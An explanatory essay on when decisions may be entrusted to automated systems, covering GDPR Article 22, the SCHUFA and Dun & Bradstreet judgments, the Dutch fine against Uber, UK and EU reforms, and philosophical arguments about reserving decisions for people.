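# International principles for entrusting decisions to automated systems

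## What does it mean to entrust a decision to an automated system?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision or to produce an output that a decision is based on. Governments use it to pay student grants, fine speeding drivers and grade visa applications. Companies use it to grant credit, remove content from platforms and assign work. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). The Dutch government began to mechanise its student grants in the mid-1960s.

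Data protection law restricts some automated decisions, chiefly those that software makes alone about an individual from that person's data, but it does not settle in general which decisions a person or body may hand to a machine. National law is often unsettled too. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has begun to examine whether automated decisions by public bodies need new legislation. It called a legal framework for them perhaps "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. The international question is wider, because it includes both when the holder of a power may delegate a decision to a system and who has the authority to set that rule across borders.

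### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Definitions of automated decision-making vary in breadth, but most cover more than AI. Wolswinkel's *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (2022) treats AI as one subset of automated decision-making. It was written for the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. The study also draws a distinction, used throughout the field, between determinative use, where the system's output is the decision and no person decides the case, and supportive use, where a person makes the decision and the output is one input to it.

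Dutch speeding fines around 2000 were an almost pure case of determinative use. A roadside camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data into a computer, and a central collection agency's system generated the fine and sent it out. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) found in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that no official considered a case unless the driver appealed.

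Supportive use is harder to recognise. Bovens and Zouridis write that by the early 1980s Dutch grants officers were still formally responsible for assessing each student's application, but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Wolswinkel calls the line between the two uses "somewhat artificial" because officials who lack time or expertise may let a supportive output settle the case. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice in organisations, applies a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that helps to explain how this happens. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An official who sees only a score and a proposed outcome may have formal authority but little real authority.

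Constant agreement with the system does not prove that this has happened, since a careful official will nearly always agree with a good system. One has to know whether she could have discovered an error in the output and had the power and time to decide differently.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments must follow, covers both full and partial automation, so less depends on the line between them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, partial automation includes a score, a recommendation or even a summary that an officer reads before making her own decision. Departments therefore cannot avoid the directive by leaving the final decision to an officer, but the directive also covers a great deal of simple office software.

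### Written rules, learned rules and the people who write them

A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote, while a learned system derives its own way of sorting cases from examples. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate learning with a spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the system finds patterns in them that it uses to classify new emails. Developers can train a fraud detector on labelled transactions in the same way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to challenge an outcome, because a person chose each written rule, but the weight of each factor in a learned system may come from the data without anyone having specified it.

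The boundary between AI and other software is not always clear. The EU's AI Act excludes software that only executes rules "defined solely by natural persons", yet the European Commission counts some older expert systems that reason from hand-encoded knowledge as AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, points out a further problem with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for turning several factors into a probability. According to its paper *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the method falls outside the definition when it is used to improve mathematical optimisation but inside it elsewhere, including when it helps to assess who is eligible for public benefits.

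The Government of Canada instead asks whether the system replaces or assists human judgment, whatever technique it uses. A short list of hand-written criteria can meet that test if the criteria embody someone's experience and discretion. This seems the better test for deciding what may be delegated, because people can build judgment into software of any kind.

System designers exercise discretion even when the software seems only to carry out the law. Legislation is seldom written in a form that a computer can run, so somebody has to choose definitions, give vague terms a fixed meaning and decide how one process feeds the next. Bovens and Zouridis regard the designers who do this as the successors of the officials who once decided at the counter. Designers of the Dutch student finance system, for instance, built one reading of the travel expenses scheme into the algorithm, and the administrative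 court did not accept it. When a designer misreads a provision, the system gets every affected case wrong in the same direction until someone notices, whereas an official's misreading affects only the cases she handles.

This also blurs the distinction between individual and general decisions. An individual decision concerns one or more particular people, such as whether to award a grant or a building permit. A general decision sets a rule or divides a resource for a whole class of people, as a bye-law or a budget does. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law principles, mainly covers individual decisions but also includes orders, bye-laws and regulations. The Canadian directive excludes government decisions that do not directly affect clients' rights, interests or privileges. Encoding a rule has the effect of a general decision, but the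 people concerned encounter it only as thousands of individual ones. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the designers' power is a problem of political control more than of legality, because courts and appeal bodies developed to check how officials apply rules to cases, while the designers are in effect drafting the rules.

### What delegation hands over

Delegation here means letting a system settle a question that a person or body has the power and duty to settle. That power must have a source, such as a statute that lets an agency award or refuse a benefit, an employment contract that lets an employer dismiss a worker, or terms of service that let a platform close an account. The operator is the person or body that uses the system for its own purposes and controls its use. *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) identifies the operator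 as the party that benefits from running the system and controls its risks, and in principle applies the term to both companies and public authorities. The affected person is anyone, including a company, whose rights, status or interests the decision affects.

How much the holder hands over varies in more than one way. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes authority (which decisions a system may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them). Software that may reorder packaging up to a small fixed sum without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little authority. The distinction has become more pressing with AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of steps they choose themselves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add features of the task, including whether anyone can verify or undo the result.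 A person can discard a draft email but cannot so easily undo a sent email or a financial trade. They also warn that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding of the original intention can pass down the chain if each agent simply complies.

Public law is stricter about who may hand over which decisions. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, restates the English position in a lecture that a public decision-maker must neither delegate its discretion nor fetter it. Discretion is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case, and an authority fetters it by committing itself in advance to a policy that admits no exceptions. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, notes an accepted qualification called the Carltona doctrine, under which civil servants take decisions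 in a minister's name. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that the law does not regard this as delegation, because the official acts as the minister's alter ego and the decision is the minister's own. Sales raises the difficulty of whether an algorithm can stand in the official's position.

A power can be delegated without anyone signing an act of delegation. Wolswinkel reports the argument that full automation amounts to delegation in fact, because the authority to which the law gave the power no longer meaningfully oversees its use. On this view, the authority must be able to show that an official considered the relevant data and had the competence to change the result. He also reports a counterargument, that administrative law increasingly accepts consistent policies if they leave room for unusual cases, and that software is good at consistency.

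An authority can avoid the prohibition if the legislature abolishes the discretion. Dutch grants officers once had so much discretion that one student received less because, as a girl, she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department decided that students who could afford a car could pay for their own education. The Student Finance Act of 1986 replaced such judgments with a detailed assessment procedure. Traffic law changed in a similar way in 1990. Public prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if a driver convincingly established that a road sign had been missing, but the new law no longer permitted this. Neither reform delegated discretion to a computer, since each left almost none to delegate. Yet computers had helped to bring the change about because, as Bovens and Zouridis observe, automating one step requires an organisation to standardise the steps before it. A principle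 that dealt only with delegation would not cover discretion removed in this way.

Legislatures have long given power to bodies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, therefore looks to the law on government agencies for rules on when delegation may occur, what it may include and which procedures keep the recipient to its task. The comparison is useful but limited because an agency, unlike an automated system, has officials who can testify and lose their jobs.

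That difference explains why responsibility does not pass to the system along with the task. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define delegation between people and AI systems as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. This definition works for describing how to divide work, but not for responsibility in the legal sense of having to answer for a decision. The Council of Europe takes the position that machines cannot be held accountable, and that the law should therefore treat a decision made through an algorithmic system as if public officials had made it. Wolswinkel reports the view that a public body still answers for the quality of the decisions when it buys the system from a contractor.

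### Principles, rules and the texts that contain them

A rule attaches a fixed consequence to stated facts. For example, a driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a set fine. A principle, such as equal treatment or proportionality, is something a decision-maker respects and weighs, and its application depends on the case. A criterion is a test for whether a rule or a body of rules applies. The data protection criteria are examples, as are the five conditions of the Canadian directive, which include use by a federal department and use on real cases rather than experiments. A system that fails any of the five is outside the directive. Software applies rules far better than principles. Bovens and Zouridis point out that a statute with an if/then structure translates easily into a decision tree, unlike one that lists interests for an official to weigh.

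A text's legal force is separate from its content. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Soft law consists of declarations, recommendations and guidelines that states or bodies adopt without legally binding themselves. The Council of Europe nonetheless attributes political and moral authority to the recommendations of its Committee of Ministers, because every member state agreed to their adoption unless it entered a reservation, and because states widely apply them. Soft law may also explain a binding text. The European Commission does this in its guidelines on the AI Act, where it acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

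Model rules are written like legislation but have no legal force unless a lawmaker adopts them. The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation that works on law reform, has published model rules on assessing the impact of automated systems in public administration. The principles that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wrote for the same institute are not binding either, even though most of them use the word "shall".

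### Four test cases

Four decisions, chosen to differ in the respects that matter, give any proposed principle something to work on.

Case (a) is the calculation of child benefit from a child's age and place of residence. The decision is individual, the system is rule-based and the use is determinative. The Government of Canada's directive does not cover legislatively defined rules on age and province of residence when applying them takes no judgment. Age is usually simple to determine, but residence may not be. If a child spends alternate weeks with parents in two countries, somebody has to decide what counts as living in one of them before the software can run.

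In case (b) a learned score selects which benefit claimants an agency will investigate for fraud. Sales mentions an opaque algorithm that the British Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, it would investigate. The score is supportive in the decision to stop a benefit, since an investigator still has to look into the claim, but it may be determinative in the choice of whom to investigate. Smuha (2025), in *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, describes a Dutch case in which tax authorities used a system with discriminatory indicators to estimate the risk of fraud in childcare benefits. Thousands of families fell into debt when the state reclaimed everything it had paid them. Dutch law also contributed, because at the time it allowed the state to demand full repayment on mere suspicion or for an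 honest mistake.

Case (c) is the decision whether to remove a child from a family. Depending on the country, a court or a public authority makes this decision, and the law leaves it wide discretion. The Council of Europe lists care proceedings among the matters that engage rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects family life. Sales reports that local authorities in the United Kingdom have used inscrutable algorithms to support decisions in children's social care. A score built for another purpose can also contribute indirectly to a child's removal. Smuha recounts that some of the Dutch families who had to repay childcare benefits became so poor that their children went into foster care.

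In case (d), the company that runs the electricity grid cannot supply everyone, and its software chooses which districts lose power and for how long. The software uses demand, line capacity and the location of hospitals, but no personal data. It allocates a scarce resource among districts and names no individual, though a resident may depend on a ventilator at home. If there is no time for a person to consider each disconnection, an engineer, a regulator or a learned model makes much of the decision earlier by ranking the districts.

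## What do data protection rules settle, and what do they leave open?

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It descends from a French law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on an automated profile of the person concerned. Public authorities and private parties could use such a profile when assessing behaviour, as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. The law also let people learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used the results against them.

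Only the French rule for authorities and private parties, not the one for courts, passed into EU law. Article 15 of Directive 95/46, adopted in 1995, required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate their creditworthiness, reliability, performance at work or the like. The directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. Unlike the French rule for courts, which kept profiles out of one kind of decision because of what the court had to decide, the EU rule depends on how much of the decision comes from the machine.

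The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, added explicit consent as a further exception. It also moved the reference to evaluating personal aspects from the article to recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. A simple calculation of child benefit, as in case (a), therefore fits the wording of Article 22. Someone could still argue from the recital that the rule concerns assessments of people, not arithmetic.

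The closest international equivalent is Article 9(1)(a) of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty as amended by a 2018 protocol. States outside Europe may join the treaty. The article gives every individual a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It puts more weight on hearing the person than on having an official decide. A law can override the right if it contains suitable safeguards. As of mid-2025, the protocol had not entered into force because too few states had ratified it.

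### What Article 22 prohibits and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right of the individual, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an operator can breach it even if nobody objects. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case. The court identified three conditions that must all hold for the prohibition to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR adds a fourth, because it covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person.

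The regulation does not define "decision", and the CJEU interprets the word broadly. Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a benefit. A similarly significant effect may leave a person's rights unchanged but affect them as seriously, as the refusal of a loan can.

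The word "solely" causes more trouble, because an operator could ask an employee to confirm every output and then claim that a person had decided. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), rejected that approach in 2025 draft guidance. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft required human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when the case called for it.

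An automated decision that meets all the conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 guidelines that automation is not necessary for a contract if the company has an effective and less intrusive way to achieve the same goal. A lender that receives ten thousand applications a day therefore has a better claim to the contract exception than one that receives ten.

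Each exception comes with safeguards. A controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must secure the same rights and require the controller to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The person is also entitled to know about the automated decision-making and to receive meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences.

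### Comparable rules outside the EU

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 closely follows the 1995 directive. Section 71 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that is meant to profile someone, with exceptions for contracts and for laws or codes of conduct that contain safeguards. Unlike European law, the Act also protects companies and other legal persons where its provisions can apply to them, so a small firm that loses a credit line because of an automated score can invoke section 71.

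Article 20 of Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing that affect their interests, but the law does not prohibit such decisions. The original text required a natural person to carry out the review. Brazil removed that requirement in 2019, so the wording no longer rules out a review by another machine.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decision-making to ensure fair results, and forbids them from charging people unreasonably different prices. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The duty of fairness applies whether or not a human took part, so in that respect it is wider than the European rule in Article 22.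 Like the European rule, all three laws apply to the use of personal information.

### Credit scores and blocked drivers

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and withheld the factors it had used and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

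On that account, the score merely supported the bank's decision. The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to conclude, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that a narrow reading would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation of the logic from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank would generally be unable to give one because it lacked the information.

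The ruling closes a loophole, but it rests on how banks behaved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the court's finding about refusals. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and only an input at a bank that often departs from it. The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score for it to count as a decision. A scoring company may not know whether its scores qualify, since that depends on how its clients use them.

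Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned what a person can learn about such a score. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that one fewer unpaid bill would have been enough.

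datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, quotes the judgment as requiring an explanation that is concise and easily accessible as well as intelligible. A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not exclude the customer's access in every case that involves a trade secret. This gives contestability some substance, since a person who knows which entry counted against her can check whether it is true.

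In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, for making fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, dates the decision to 17 August and ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR.

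Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, this included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting rides without intending to complete them. The systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily or, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority classified the blocks as automated decisions because no human intervened, and considered their effect significant because a blocked driver cannot earn.

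Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, that part of the finding fails, because those decisions would not have been "solely" automated. The part about temporary blocks for suspected fraud would remain. The number of drivers matters more to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the rule. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded that Uber had stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court had given a final decision. The appeal could matter. According to PPC Land, courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, close to 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines.

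### Looser rules in the United Kingdom and perhaps the EU

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D. An operator may now fully automate significant decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The law still prohibits such decisions when they use sensitive data, with limited exceptions.

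The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as such involvement. That may bring certainty, but it also allows a minister to change which decisions the rule covers.

For most decisions, British law has moved from restricting automation in advance to offering a remedy afterwards. That remedy is of little use to people who do not know they have it. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published in 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know about their right to human intervention, and nothing suggests that awareness is much higher in Britain.

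The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, it would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make explicit that a controller may decide by automated means alone even if a human could make the decision. This would weaken the argument that automation is unnecessary for a contract whenever a person could do the job. Uber might have found its system easier to defend under that text, but the complaint about poor information would still have stood.

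The amendment is not law. EU legislators adopted the AI-related part of the wider package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, but the changes to the GDPR are taking longer. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on them on 21 October. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The present Article 22 applies until those negotiations end.

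### Decisions that fall outside

Article 22 does not cover a decision that fails any one of its conditions, however serious the consequences. For example, the software behind the power cuts in case (d) uses no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply. Yet a resident who depends on a ventilator may suffer far more from a power cut than a customer does from being refused a phone contract.

The definition of personal data is in dispute. The Council wants to add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which a code replaces names and other direct identifiers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could then be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Council's supporters say this is a clarification that does not change the definition. The privacy organisation noyb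 believes it would narrow the definition and regularly put user IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

The outcome could affect automated decisions in a way that recalls SCHUFA. Suppose an independent company receives coded records, calculates a risk score for each and returns the scores to a client that can match the codes to names. If the records do not count as personal data when the company holds them, the company may not have to give the people concerned an explanation, and the client may again be unable to give one.

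The GDPR also does not protect organisations. If a marketplace's software closes a sole trader's account, she can rely on Article 22. If she runs the same shop through a company, the decision affects the company, which has no such right, even though she may lose the same income. A construction firm also lacks this right when a public authority's software excludes it from a tender.

Article 22 is harder to apply to decisions about groups. Software that assigns police patrols to neighbourhoods selects areas rather than individuals. Officers may stop residents of a heavily patrolled district more often, but an officer decides on each stop. Article 22 therefore gives residents no obvious way to challenge the choice of district.

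General rules fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR for a related reason. A city might use a learned model to decide how many points applicants for social housing should get for homelessness, illness or overcrowding. If the model learned from thousands of personal files, the GDPR would apply to the training. But the model's output is a rule for all applicants rather than a decision about a particular one. Article 22 becomes relevant, if at all, when software applies the points to a particular family, and by then the points have already determined which needs take priority.

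Courts have narrowed the gap for supportive use more than any other, but much of it remains. A judge in case (c) who reads a risk score along with social workers' reports and the parents' evidence makes the decision herself. The reasoning in SCHUFA could cover the score only if she followed it almost automatically. Case (b) is harder. The agency can argue that an investigation is not a significant effect, and that an investigator, not the score, decides whether to stop the benefit. On this argument, each step fails a different condition, even though the claimant would have kept her benefit undisturbed if the score had been lower.

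The requirement that a decision significantly affect a person also leaves out harm that is small for each person but large in total. PPC Land notes that profiling used only to select the advertisement someone sees will generally not meet this requirement. Software that ranks news probably won't either. If it moves a report about a local election from third place to thirtieth, each reader loses little, but the town may lose its only shared source of information about the election.

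The GDPR also does not cover activities outside EU law, such as national security, or member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. Article 22 therefore does not apply to a military system that proposes targets from names and telephone records, even though the system processes personal data and its proposals can lead to people's deaths. A separate 2016 directive covers police and prosecutors. It prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Convention 108+ has no general exclusion for defence, but it allows states to make exceptions by law where these are necessary and proportionate.

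### Permission and suitability

Even where Article 22 applies, it does not separate questions that suit a machine from questions that do not. Software might automatically block a driver's account because the driving licence has expired, or because it has classified a detour as an attempt to inflate the fare. Checking whether a licence has expired only requires comparing dates. A detour may have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked to stop at a pharmacy, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it. Article 22 treats the two blocks alike because both are solely automated and both stop the driver's income.

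The GDPR's exceptions do not distinguish decisions that are appropriate for software from those that are not. The contract exception depends on what the business needs. The consent exception depends on the person's agreement, but a driver's consent does not improve a system that cannot tell a fraudulent detour from an honest one. Authorisation by law comes closest, since a legislature can consider whether a decision is appropriate for software. But the GDPR requires the legislature only to provide safeguards, and gives it no criterion for choosing which decisions to authorise.

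Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said after the Uber decision that a computer should not by itself make decisions with major consequences for people. Many would agree with that principle, but it is stricter than Article 22, which allows such decisions under any of its exceptions. In another respect the article is too strict, because it prohibits the licence check unless an exception applies, although few people would want an official to compare the dates.

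Some parts of the regime come close to addressing suitability. The safeguards that the CJEU requires of an authorising law include sound statistical methods and measures against error, so a legislature could not lawfully authorise a system that was little better than chance. But this standard covers only how well the system performs, so it would not help someone who believed that a person should make the decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Recital 71 goes further and states that automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. This resembles reserving decisions for people, but it depends only on who is affected, and the operative article does not repeat it.

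### How far the rest of data protection law reaches

A defender of the existing law could reply that Article 22 was meant to operate alongside other rules. Controllers must assess the impact of risky processing beforehand, and all processing of personal data must be fair. Courts can also read Article 22 broadly. Together these might cover much of what the article misses.

Taking the broad reading, SCHUFA brought a supposedly preparatory score within the prohibition, and regulators have since applied that reading in other fields. PPC Land mentions an Austrian decision of 2025 against automated credit indicators and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 that upheld an order against a solar company for running automated credit checks before it visited customers' homes. These cases show that judges and regulators will look past the formal division between adviser and decider. But they all concern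 a score or flag that had marked consequences for an identifiable person, so they give no basis for applying the prohibition to decisions about companies, districts or general rules.

The rules on impact assessments cover more of the systems that only support human decisions. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people on which significant decisions are based, and it omits the word "solely". The agency in case (b) would probably have to assess its fraud score, and a child protection service its risk score. The assessment must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it creates for people's rights. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before it starts. This process could lead to the conclusion that the question should not be given to a machine. However,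 the controller assesses its own project, has no general duty to publish the assessment, and has no list of unsuitable questions to work from.

The fairness principle has the widest scope within data protection law because it governs any processing of personal data, whoever makes the final decision. The CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA that a national law authorising automated decisions cannot set it aside. A court could conceivably hold that it is unfair to let software alone weigh a parent's affection for a child, even with consent. The court would then be developing a rule about suitability case by case, and operators would learn what is permitted only after they had built their systems. For individuals whose data a system uses, this part of the reply is partly persuasive, because the law has the means to fill the gap but has seldom used them.

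These means work only when a system uses personal data, and whether it does can depend on an incidental design choice. The electricity company in case (d) might decide to add a register of residents who depend on ventilators, so that its software could spare their districts. The company would then be processing health data, which would subject it to the GDPR's strictest rules and probably require an impact assessment. If it deleted the register, it could use the same software to cut off the same residents without any of those duties.

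## Why might a decision belong with a person even if a machine decides it well?

The view that people should decide some questions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes predates the French law of 1978. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, defended it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He conceded that a computer might reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a psychiatrist's office, but he thought nobody should give it such work because it would always decide on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He believed that a computer stood outside human affairs and that its reasons could not fit the setting of the decision.

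In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) argued that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know less about a village than its residents do and still treat its sick better than they can. Whether a computer can do the same is a matter of evidence, and the right kind of evidence depends on the decision. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so a good record is enough and the reasons hardly matter. A professor's grades can't be checked against results in this way, so one has to examine how she justifies them. Moor thought that computers could justify their decisions too. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice, satisfied experts in 75 percent of cases in an early evaluation.

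Moor thought that people should choose basic goals and values, and the priorities among them, however competent computers become, because people judge every other decision by these. This was the only decision he reserved for people. He considered three other rules: that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, that people make more competently, or that people cannot override. He rejected all three because following them could do more harm than breaking them. For example, if computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, there would be a strong case for denying passengers the override.

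Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this reservation cannot work because values are intertwined with the way computers decide. In case (b), for example, whoever sets the fraud score that triggers an investigation also decides how many honest claimants the agency may investigate to catch one dishonest one. Moor could answer that a person should set that threshold, but a learned system may also rank claimants by priorities that nobody chose. People therefore keep the decision Moor reserved for them only if someone looks for the value choices inside ordinary software and makes them deliberately.

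### The case for a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the fullest argument against a general right to have a person decide. He considers people who receive benefits or penalties from the American state. Huq argues that every learned system would satisfy a right to some human involvement, because people design and train it. The right means something only if a person has to act after the system has classified someone, so its defenders must explain what that person would add.

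A human decision-maker would often add mistakes. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that machine-led decisions on whom to release could cut the share of repeat offenders from 20 to 10 percent. His main example is sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of written rules, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. One study found that a defendant could receive six months more just because the case went to a harsh judge, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq also cites two studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it.

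The sentencing evidence is indirect because it compares rules with discretion rather than machines with people. People wrote the guidelines and judges applied them. A disparity between sentences also does not show which one was wrong, and Huq accepts that calling it unwarranted requires a view of why we punish. Still, the evidence undermines the assumption that adding a person makes a decision more careful.

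Huq proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches results. For example, about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq's right would also include due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

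Huq sets two limits. Employers should not use a machine to evaluate staff if they have no good measure of performance for it to predict, and nobody should use one for morally charged judgments. The second limit is a large concession to defenders of human decisions. Removing a child from a family, as in case (c), is surely a morally charged judgment, so Huq would presumably leave it to people. He disagrees with those defenders mostly about high-volume matters such as welfare, hiring and the predictions behind bail.

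Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human decisions do not show that automated ones would be better, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. If they are right, Huq's exception could cover many of the decisions he assigns to machines.

Different reasons for having a person make a decision can support different rules. *The right to human decision*, a paper on proposals that many governments have endorsed, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a complete exclusion of machines from certain decisions.

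### Dignity

The best-known form of the argument from dignity begins with the "object formula", which *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) discusses from a German and European perspective. Under this formula, every person has intrinsic worth, so nobody may treat her as a mere object for someone else's purposes. The next premise is that software treats her as an object when it judges her by numbers derived from groups and ignores her own situation. If dignity is inviolable, as German and EU law declare, no gain in efficiency can justify such treatment.

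The premise about software is the weak one. Officials sort people by numbers too, as Orwat and colleagues acknowledge. Being judged by a person can also be humiliating. Huq describes a powerful stranger airing and evaluating a claimant's flaws, perhaps in a hurry or with some dislike, and suggests that an impersonal machine might leave the claimant more dignity. Orwat and colleagues also write that nobody has yet worked out the criteria for assessing when an automated decision endangers dignity. A legislator therefore cannot use the object formula alone to decide which decisions to prohibit.

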